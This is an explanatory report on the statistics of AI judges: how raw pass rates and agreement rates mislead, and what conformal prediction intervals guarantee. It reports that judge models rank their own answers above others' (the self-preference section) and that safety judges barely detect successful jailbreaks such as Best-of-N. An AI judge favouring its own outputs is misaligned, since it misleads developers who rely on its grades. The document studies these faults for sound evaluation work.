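# Statistical guarantees for AI judges, and why a unified framework is hard to build

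## What is an AI judge, and what would it mean to guarantee its performance?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system. It takes a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, such as "correct", "four out of five" or "answer A is better than answer B". The system that wrote the answers is the *evaluated model*. AI judges now do much of the grading that people used to do, but they make mistakes, so statisticians have begun to work out how reliable their verdicts are. Their results are guarantees, for instance that a model's true pass rate lies between 52% and 68%, with 95% confidence. A guarantee's *target quantity* is the exact number or event it is about. Much of the confusion in this field arises because two guarantees with the same "95%" can have different target quantities.

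### How a judge works

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides a judge's input into four parts: the item to grade, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, if there is one, a reference answer. The criteria can be general (is the text fluent and accurate?) or specific to the task (does the summary include every key point?). Besides its verdict, a judge can return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The statistical methods mostly use just the verdict, sometimes with a measure of the judge's confidence in it.

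Verdicts usually come in one of three formats. In pass-or-fail grading, the judge labels a single answer good or bad. In rating, it scores a single answer on a scale, commonly 1 to 5. In comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), pass-or-fail grading is among the most common formats in practice. It is also the easiest to analyse, so most of the mathematics begins with it.

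A judge's results in one format can't always be converted into another. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may rate one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the lower-rated answer when comparing the two side by side. It may also prefer answer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A guarantee about a judge's ratings therefore does not extend to its choices between answers.

AI judges have replaced much human grading of open-ended text because human grading is slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a million pairs of answers, which no team of annotators could realistically compare. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, and often miss qualities such as coherence. A judge is cheap to run at scale, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions. The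 practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

The judge can be a general-purpose model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 such judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

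### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants to know how often its medical chatbot gives good answers, and doctors can grade a few hundred of them. The *human label* is the verdict of a person or panel, and most methods treat it as the truth. Here, an answer is labeled "good" if two of three doctors approve it. Researchers settle disagreements among graders in different ways. Jung and colleagues take the majority view. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, average three ratings for the summaries they study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people either agree or have a rule for resolving their differences.

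The *calibration set* consists of items that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge, and the company uses it to measure the judge's errors. In this example, it is the 200 answers that the doctors and the judge have both graded. The *target data* are the items the company wants to draw a conclusion about, most of which have no human label. These might be 10,000 other answers that only the judge has graded.

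*Sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it rejects. A judge that passes 90 of every 100 good answers and rejects 70 of every 100 bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Lee and colleagues use the same figures for their main illustration, and the rest of this report uses this judge as its example.

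*Youden's J* combines the two rates into one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the example judge, J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and J is the gap between those two rates. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. A judge that flips a coin also has a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1.

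The original papers differ in which answers they count as "positive". In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat a bad answer as the positive case because they want to detect failures. Under that convention, the example judge has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The difference is still 0.6, so J is the same under both conventions.

*Exchangeability* is the assumption that links the calibration set to the target data. A sequence of items is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely, meaning that shuffling the items leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the company picks 200 of last month's 10,200 answers at random for the doctors to grade, the assumption holds because only chance separates the graded answers from the rest. It would probably fail if the doctors graded answers from January and the company applied the results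 to answers from June, after an update to the chatbot. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that items drawn without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable, even though each draw affects what remains for the next.

A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed but unknown number, such as 52% to 68% for the chatbot's true pass rate. A *prediction interval* is a range for a single outcome not yet observed, such as 3 to 5 for the rating the doctors would give the next answer. An interval's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true value. More data can make a confidence interval very narrow, but not a prediction interval, because individual answers vary in quality. With 10,000 human ratings, the company could estimate the chatbot's average rating to within a few hundredths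 of a point, but the next answer might still earn a 2 or a 5.

A *false certification* occurs when a test approves a model that does not meet the standard. For example, the company requires a failure rate below 10%, but the test approves the chatbot when its true rate is 12%. Statisticians call this a Type I error.

### Six things a guarantee can be about

In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) reviewed statistical work on evaluating AI and concluded that the field still lacked a unified methodology and terminology for its common problems. Developing one for AI judges is hard partly because guarantees concern at least six different things.

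| What the guarantee is about | Example | What is random | What "95%" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | The doctors would rate this answer between 3 and 5 | The calibration set and the new item | Over repeated draws of both, at least 95% of intervals contain the human label |
| The verdicts a judge gives when it may abstain | People agree with at least 90% of the verdicts it gives | The calibration set, which determines when the judge abstains | At least 95% of calibration sets lead to a rule that meets the 90% target |
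| A model's average score | The true pass rate lies between 52% and 68% | The target items and the calibration set | 95% of repeated studies give an interval that contains the true average |
| The difference between two models | Model A's true pass rate is 1 to 7 points above model B's | The target items and the calibration set or sets | 95% of repeated studies give an interval that contains the true difference |
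| A pass/fail certificate | The model's failure rate is below 10% | The target items and the calibration set, and so the decision | A model that does not meet the standard fails the test at least 95% of the time |
| The judge's own accuracy | The judge's J lies between 0.49 and 0.71 | The calibration set | 95% of calibration sets give an interval that contains the true value |

The 95% here is an average over calibration sets and over items. A company normally has just one calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that with 1,000 calibration items and a target of 90%, the long-run coverage from any particular calibration set typically falls between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean coverage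 across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can leave a user well below that mean. Because the 95% is also an average over items, it can hide failures on a particular kind of item. If 95% of the chatbot's questions are in English and 5% in Welsh, intervals that always contain the doctors' rating for English and never for Welsh still have 95% coverage.

**Verdicts with abstention.** Jung and colleagues' guarantee has two percentages that are easy to mix up. The user sets a level of agreement with people, say 90%, and the probability that the calibration set will produce a rule that achieves it, say 95%. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, because it limits how often an unlucky set produces a rule that misses the target. But it doesn't specify how many items the judge will decide, so a judge that gives a verdict on only 5 items in 100 can satisfy it.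 The share of items that receive a verdict is the judge's *acceptance rate*. Many papers, including Jung and colleagues', call it "coverage", which can be confused with the coverage of an interval.

A model's true average score is a fixed number, while the interval varies from study to study. So "95%" describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true average over many studies, not the probability that it lies between 52% and 68% in this one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this mistake to be widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. An interval's meaning also depends on which sources of chance it counts. Lee and colleagues include both the draw of target items and the draw of calibration items. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a company can nearly eliminate the first source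 of error by grading more answers, but reducing the second requires more labels from the doctors.

A comparison of two models can target either the gap between their pass rates, such as 80% against 75%, or the win rate, the share of questions on which people prefer model A's answer. Fiedler observes that many evaluation systems measure pass rates for single models and that people then reuse them for comparisons, so the gap is often the natural target. Separate intervals for A and B do not supply an interval for the gap. If each has 95% coverage, the only guarantee in general is that both contain the true pass rates at least 90% of the time. The calculation must also account for the two models usually answering the same questions.

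**A pass/fail certificate.** Feng and colleagues presume that a model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the evidence against that presumption is strong enough. The 5% is the highest acceptable chance of approving a model that should fail. Readers may instead want to know the chance that a certified model is bad, which can be very different. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 90 of which do not meet the standard. If the test wrongly approves 5% of those, it issues 4.5 false certificates on average. If it also approves half of the ten good models, nearly half of all the certificates are wrong, even though the 5% guarantee holds.

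The table's interval for the example judge's own accuracy comes from a simple calculation based on 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by the doctors, and it is rather wide. An accuracy figure is meaningful only for a specified kind of answer from a specified model. Fiedler tested the model Mistral Large as a judge of answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Its J was about 0.38 (interval 0.28 to 0.49) when it graded answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B, but only about 0.09 (interval −0.06 to 0.25) when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B. The second interval includes zero, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers may have carried no information.

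### Any sample size, or only large samples

Some guarantees hold for any number of items, while others hold only in the limit and become accurate as the number of items grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the first kind "finite-sample" and the second "asymptotic". Papers do not always specify which kind a guarantee is.

Conformal prediction, the usual method for putting an interval around a single verdict, gives finite-sample guarantees under exchangeability. So does the abstention rule of Jung and colleagues, who compute an exact bound from the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in repeated yes-or-no trials). For averages, the choice of method depends on the data. Dobriban lists exact binomial methods for pass-or-fail outcomes, inequalities such as Hoeffding's for scores within fixed limits, and, for large samples, the normal approximation, which treats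 the error of an average as following a bell curve.

The normal approximation can fail badly on small samples. Suppose the doctors label 20 good answers and the judge passes all 20. The textbook formula puts the judge's sensitivity at 100%, with a margin of error of zero, while an exact binomial interval runs from 83% to 100%. Lee and colleagues also use a normal approximation, but they first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width. Their guarantee still relies on large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, find that error bars from the normal approximation are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones. They advise against using the approximation below a few hundred items.

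A judge's calibration set can have many labels overall but too few bad answers to estimate specificity precisely. If only 10 of its 200 answers are bad, the specificity estimate uses only those 10.

The distinction between finite-sample and large-sample guarantees can be unclear. Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certification as finite-sample, but their theorem limits the error to the chosen level plus a remainder, which shrinks as the judge grades more answers and people label more good and bad ones. They acknowledge that the method relies on normal approximations, which may lose precision when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare. It seems fairer to call this a large-sample guarantee that accounts for the size of the calibration set.

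A guarantee that holds at every sample size requires a wider interval. Suppose people label 1,000 answers as good or bad. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 percentage points either side of the observed pass rate, while the normal approximation gives at most 3.1. With very few labels, a finite-sample guarantee can hold but the interval can be too wide to be useful. At the 95% level, the standard conformal method needs at least 19 calibration items before it can exclude any value. With 18, its interval for a rating from 1 to 5 is the whole scale.

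## Why are raw scores and agreement rates not enough?

The simplest way to report an AI judge's results is to give the share of answers it passed, perhaps noting that the judge agrees with people 85% or 90% of the time. Grading more answers makes that share more precise but doesn't correct the judge's systematic mistakes. With 10,000 graded answers, the random error in the pass rate is about one percentage point, but the judge's mistakes can easily shift the rate by ten points.

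### What a raw pass rate measures

The answers that a judge passes are a mixture of good answers it was right to pass and bad answers it should have rejected. Good answers contribute the true pass rate times the judge's sensitivity. Bad answers contribute their own share times the rate at which the judge wrongly passes them, which is one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives:

expected raw pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

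For the example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate.

| True pass rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 72% | 6% | 78% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low. Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes sign at a true rate of 75%, where the judge accepts as many bad answers as it rejects good ones. The table also shows that a real improvement from 75% to 80% appears as 75% to 78%. Any real gain is multiplied by the judge's J, which is 0.6, so a gain of 5 points appears as 3.

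If the judge had the same error rates on every model, its errors would distort the scores but keep the models in order. Fiedler's results for Mistral Large, whose J differed widely between two models' answers, suggest that this assumption is unsafe. Suppose model A's true pass rate is 80% and model B's is 77%. The judge accepts 90% of good answers from both models, but it rejects 70% of A's bad answers and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. A's raw score is then 78% and B's is 80.8%. B leads by 2.8 points despite being the worse model, and grading more answers would only make this wrong result look more certain.

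### What an agreement rate leaves open

Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. But agreement doesn't measure the bias in the pass rate, because disagreement is the sum of false passes and false failures, while the bias is the difference between them. When the true pass rate is 75%, the example judge agrees with people on 85% of answers and its raw score is correct. When the true rate is 90%, agreement rises to 88%, but the raw score is 6 points too low.

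*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives the worst-case error. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of a model's answers, the model's raw score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, which happens when all the judge's mistakes go the same way. With 90% agreement, a model with a true pass rate of 75% could score anywhere from 65% to 85%.

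When two models are compared, the possible error doubles, because the judge might overrate one and underrate the other. The agreement rate r alone therefore guarantees the right order only if the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by just a few points. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a reliable ranking would require more than 99% agreement on each evaluated model separately.

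This is a worst case, and real judges seldom make all their mistakes in one direction. But published agreement rates are well below 99%. In the relatively careful audit for *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 responses, and the judge, GPT-5.5, matched their majority label on 90.8% of the valid cases. At that rate, the share of responses the judge assigns to any one category could still be off by up to 9.2 percentage points.

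Some agreement is also just luck. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) is a common correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 0 for a judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge. *Reliability without Validity* reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the difference to chance, but chance alone can't explain it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. A more likely explanation is that the paper's agreement rate leaves out items that people called a tie, while its κ seems to include them. κ also doesn't solve the problem of bias, because a single number doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are mostly false passes or false failures.

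### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge can even put models in exactly the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, where the judge uses its own answers as the answer key. They assume that each evaluated model gets right every question the judge gets right, and some that the judge gets wrong.

Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, model A 85% and model B 95%. Both models match the judge on the 80% that it gets right. On the other 20%, a model can match the judge only by being wrong too. Model A is wrong on 15% of all questions, so it scores 80% + 15% = 95%, while model B is wrong on 5% and scores 85%. Each model's score is the judge's accuracy plus the model's own *error* rate, so the score falls as the model becomes more accurate.

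Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on a real benchmark, MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They had GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, judge Claude Sonnet and some fictional models, which they created by correcting Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. It badly scrambled their order, though it didn't fully reverse it.

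The proof depends only on the evaluated models being better than the judge, not on how accurate the judge is, so it can still apply to today's judges, which are far more accurate than these older models. Developers have reason to worry about this whenever they use an existing model to grade a new one. (In the same paper, Dorner and colleagues show that correcting such a judge with human labels at best halves the number of labels needed.) The argument is much weaker when the judge has a reference answer, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

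### Known biases

Researchers have found that judges are swayed by features of answers unrelated to quality, such as the order in which two answers are shown. The usual test is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Reliability without Validity* did this on MT-Bench and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3.

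A judge with little position bias on one task can have a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from even on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of paired summaries changed 908 of Haiku's verdicts, and in 794 of those cases it picked the second summary both times. GPT-4o-mini was 4.7 points from even on MT-Bench, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that it gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of swapped pairs in a dataset of long texts.

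A high reversal rate can come from noise as well as position bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), four open-weight judges changed the winner on 55.4% of swapped pairs overall, ranging from 42% for Qwen to 79% for Gemma. A judge choosing at random would change the winner half the time, so noise could explain Qwen's rate, but Gemma's is too high for that. Showing both orders and combining the verdicts removes the advantage of a favoured position, but it can't show which answer is better if the verdicts didn't depend on quality.

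The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though it used a single set of instructions and cautions against generalising. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Its bias score, which is positive when a judge favours longer answers, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown almost no length bias in *Reliability without Validity*, so a judge that shows no bias on ordinary pairs may still favour padded answers.

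Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other models gave that same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight anonymised answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, which suggests that judges respond more to a familiar style than to a name.

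A judge's apparent bias toward its own answers can also depend on whether it ranks or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them lower scores. Ansari and colleagues also found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, although longer medical answers may be more complete. Their physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges' disagreements tend to favor their own answers, but not how far each judge is from expert opinion.

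*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, however, found no strong tendency for judges to score models from their own family more leniently. Judges may also reward a confident tone, polished grammar or neat formatting. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes for the main biases, such as 5–15% for position and 10–25% for self-preference. But newer measurements vary so much between judges and tasks that a typical figure is of little use for correcting a particular score.

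### What developers and researchers report

Few papers give enough information to judge the size of these errors. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. In 2025, 46% of the papers used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the judge against people. According to Lee and colleagues, evaluations typically report the raw score without a confidence interval.

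Healthcare studies that use AI judges are not obviously more careful than those in other fields. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a median of two human evaluators per study and calls bias testing the most significant gap in the field's methods.

Consistent practices for benchmark evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance early in 2026. In October Google advised developers to run a judge several times on the same output, correct its agreement with experts for chance, and use at least two different models, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. *Reliability without Validity* proposes a similar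 minimum, and adds a test with the order of the answers swapped and a second benchmark. The second benchmark matters because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. These checks would expose bad judges, but they don't turn a raw score into an estimate of the true pass rate.

### What is at stake

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges rank ten models and ran each judge ten times. Some models could be expected in advance to beat others, for instance because they were newer or in a more expensive tier. Of 15 such expectations, 12 held in every run of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held under every judge that tested them. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although answers cut off by a length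 limit may account for part of this.

Ayyagari also found that, under the main judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring places in the ranking were too small to distinguish from chance. This is mostly because the benchmarks have too few questions, so even a perfect judge would have the same difficulty. A published table shows neither problem. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) adds that the formulas that turn verdicts into rankings can produce a clear ranking even when judges do not follow their own scoring criteria.

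**A safety threshold.** Suppose a company will release its chatbot only if fewer than 10% of its answers are unsafe. The example judge is useless here because it rejects 10% of good answers, so even a flawless chatbot would miss the target. A lenient judge is more dangerous. Suppose it passes 99% of safe answers but catches only half of the unsafe ones. If 15% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, this judge would agree with people on about 92% of the answers but mark only 8.4% as unsafe, so the company would release the chatbot.

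Raw scores can be even more misleading when they measure attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, they recognised successful attacks only slightly better than chance. It singles out Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request until one succeeds. Such an attack may look stronger just because each attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one false "success", even if the model never does anything harmful.

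**A product release.** Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version of the chatbot is better than the old one, whose true pass rate is 75%. If the new version's true pass rate is 80%, the example judge's raw score rises by 3 points instead of 5, so the company needs nearly three times as many graded answers to detect the improvement. Suppose instead that the new version is wordier but no better, and the extra detail leads the judge to pass 45% of its bad answers instead of 30%. Its raw score rises from 75% to almost 79%, which is a larger gain than the real improvement produced.

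Repeating the evaluation would not reveal a judge's position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when they graded the same items again, yet they were among the judges most biased by position.

### When raw scores are good enough

Raw scores can still rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues point out that bias does not affect a ranking if it is the same for every model. A weaker condition is enough: if sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is above zero, the raw pass rate rises whenever the true one does. The pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more for ranking than their number. Dorner and colleagues show this with an artificial judge that gives the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. It preserved the order of the models almost perfectly, while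 the far more accurate Llama 3 70B scrambled it.

Large gaps between models also remain visible despite a good deal of judge bias. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average rank of 1.89 across all eight judges, compared with 3.37 for the next model, and the judges based on other models also ranked it first overall. The five models behind it were between 3.37 and 4.62, so a single judge with GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference could easily change their order. Ayyagari's main judge picked the same top models in all ten runs, and *CAREBench* found that its comparisons between models held up under different judges and different ways of combining them. Such comparisons may be enough for a team that only wants to discard clearly inferior versions of a product.

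Finally, a biased score can be useful if the direction of the bias is known. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing brain scans, reports that people checked 272 automated verdicts by hand and agreed with 96% of them. The judges' errors tended to be too strict, so the paper treats its reported gains as conservative. That is reasonable if the judges were about equally strict with the systems being compared. If they were stricter with the weaker system, the reported gains would be too large. Checking for this would require separate human labels for each system.

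## What does conformal prediction promise about a single verdict?

An agreement rate describes a judge's verdicts as a whole, but someone acting on a single verdict needs to know, for example, how the doctors would have rated an answer the judge rated 4. Conformal prediction turns the judge's rating into a range, such as 3 to 5, and guarantees how often such ranges contain the human label. It requires little beyond a calibration set and exchangeability. The guarantee holds even if the judge is biased, overconfident or simply bad, though the ranges may then be too wide to use.

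### Building the interval

Most studies of judges use *split* conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that needs little computation. Suppose the judge rates the medical chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, the human label is the average of three doctors' ratings, and the company has both the judge's rating and the human label for 99 answers. The company wants intervals that contain the doctors' average rating 90% of the time.

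1. For each of the 99 answers, take the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the doctors' rating. This is the judge's error on that answer.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the target by the number of calibration items plus one: 0.9 × 100 = 90. Take the 90th smallest error, and suppose it is 1 point.
4. Give each new answer an interval that runs from 1 point below the judge's rating to 1 point above it. An answer that the judge rates 4 gets the interval 3 to 5.

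With n calibration items and a permitted error rate of α (here 10%), the general rule is:

margin = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration error

The brackets mean that the company rounds up when the result is not a whole number.

### Why exchangeability is enough

If the doctors later graded the new answer too, there would be 100 errors instead of 99. Under exchangeability, the new answer's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 errors, and the interval contains the doctors' rating. The "plus one" in the formula counts the new answer. If the company had used the 89th smallest error, coverage would have been 89%.

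This assumes that no two errors are equal. Ties can only raise coverage, and they are common when ratings are whole numbers.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the guarantee holds for any prediction algorithm, so it doesn't depend on how the judge works. But the company has to finalize the judge before it looks at the calibration labels. If it rewrites the judge's instructions until they work well on those 99 answers, the judge's errors there will tend to be smaller than its error on a new one, and the 100 errors will no longer be exchangeable. This is why the method "splits" the data, using one part to develop the predictor and another to measure its errors.

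The method also works for verdicts that aren't numbers. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes it as a test of every possible label. The company checks how unusual the new item would look among the calibration items if a given label were true, and keeps the label unless the item looks too unusual. This produces a set of labels instead of an interval. When a judge chooses among several answers, the set is a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer. Building this shortlist is the first step of the method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026).

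A bare pass-or-fail verdict is too crude for conformal prediction to be useful. When 75% of answers are good, the example judge agrees with people on 85% of them, so it disagrees on about 15 of the 99 calibration answers, and the 90th smallest error is one of these disagreements. Every new answer then gets the set "pass or fail", which always contains the right verdict but gives the company no information. To separate easy answers from hard ones, the company needs a graded measure of the judge's confidence.

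### How wide the intervals are in practice

Sheng and colleagues tested nine versions of conformal prediction on judges that give ratings. The basic method gives every answer the same margin. Most of their versions adapt the margin to the answer by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating, so a judge that splits its probability between 2 and 4 can get a wider interval than one that puts nearly all of it on 4. They ran GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as judges on two collections of summaries, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and DialSumm (1,400), and on four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each. For each dataset, they calibrated on a random half and tested on the other half, and repeated this 30 times with a target coverage of 90%.

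The table gives their results for the DeepSeek judge with R2CCP, a version of conformal prediction that estimates how likely each human rating is given the judge's output. They considered it the best compromise between coverage and width. The full 1-to-5 scale has a width of 4.

| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 91.6% |
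| Summaries: fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Summaries: relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.85 | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 1.88 | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.29 | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.94 | 87.0% | 90.6% |

The last column reflects an adjustment for scales that allow only certain values. On a scale of whole numbers, 3 is the only possible rating in an interval from 2.2 to 3.9, so shrinking the interval to 3 alone doesn't lower coverage. Expanding it to 2 through 4 may raise coverage and can't lower it. Sheng and colleagues prove both points, and the adjustment helped a good deal in practice. With the Qwen judge and another version of the method, coverage on e-SNLI rose from 86.0% to 95.5%, while the average width stayed at 1.91 because some intervals shrank as others grew.

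Coverage on reasoning problems sometimes fell much further short than the table shows, to as low as 69%, which is odd for a method with a guarantee. The guarantee holds at any sample size, and a small calibration set should lead to wider intervals, not to a large shortfall averaged over 30 random splits. This casts doubt on Sheng and colleagues' suggestion that the datasets were too small for good calibration. In a further test, their coverage climbed towards 90% as the calibration set grew, whereas a correct implementation would average at least 90% throughout. They may have used the same items both to fit the model and to rank its errors. Whatever the cause, a team that uses these methods should check coverage on labelled items it has held back.

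### Is a wide interval a warning sign?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that the width of a verdict's interval indicates how far to trust that particular verdict. They used 30 SummEval articles, with eight summaries of each. Four judges rated every summary on four criteria, and Gupta and Kumar used the basic recipe to build sets of possible ratings from 1 to 5. Coverage was above 90% for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but the sets were large. On average, they contained about three of the five ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and nearly all five for fluency and consistency.

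Across 1,918 observations, the number of ratings in a prediction set had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the judge's distance from the human rating. Gupta and Kumar conclude that set size indicates which individual verdicts are unreliable. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 0.576 figure pools all the judges and criteria. Within single criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Much of the pooled correlation seems to arise because some criteria have both larger sets and larger errors than others.

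The way the sets are built also gives reason to doubt it. In the basic recipe, a judge has the same margin for every summary on a given criterion, so the size of a set depends only on where the judge's rating falls on the scale. With a margin of 2, a rating of 3 leads to a set of five ratings, a 4 to a set of four and a 5 to a set of three. The size therefore adds no information to the rating. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to have large sets for the same summaries, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the text. But judges that gave similar ratings would produce the same pattern.

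Gupta and Kumar's results for fluency seem to contradict those of Sheng and colleagues, who found narrow intervals on the same dataset. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, R2CCP's intervals were 0.92 wide, while Gupta and Kumar's sets contained 4.99 of the five ratings on average. The likely explanation is the judge's bias, since its raw fluency ratings in Sheng and colleagues' data were off by almost two points on average. The basic recipe centres its interval on the raw rating, so the margin must be wide to include the human rating. R2CCP first uses the calibration labels to model how the judge's output relates to human ratings, which removes most of the bias.

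Even so, the narrow intervals don't prove that the judge is good. According to Gupta and Kumar, nearly all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so anyone could predict the human fluency ratings fairly well without reading the summaries. The midpoints of R2CCP's fluency intervals had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with those ratings. *CS-WCP* (2026), which studies conformal sets for judges, cautions that coverage does not establish that a judge is unbiased or accurate.

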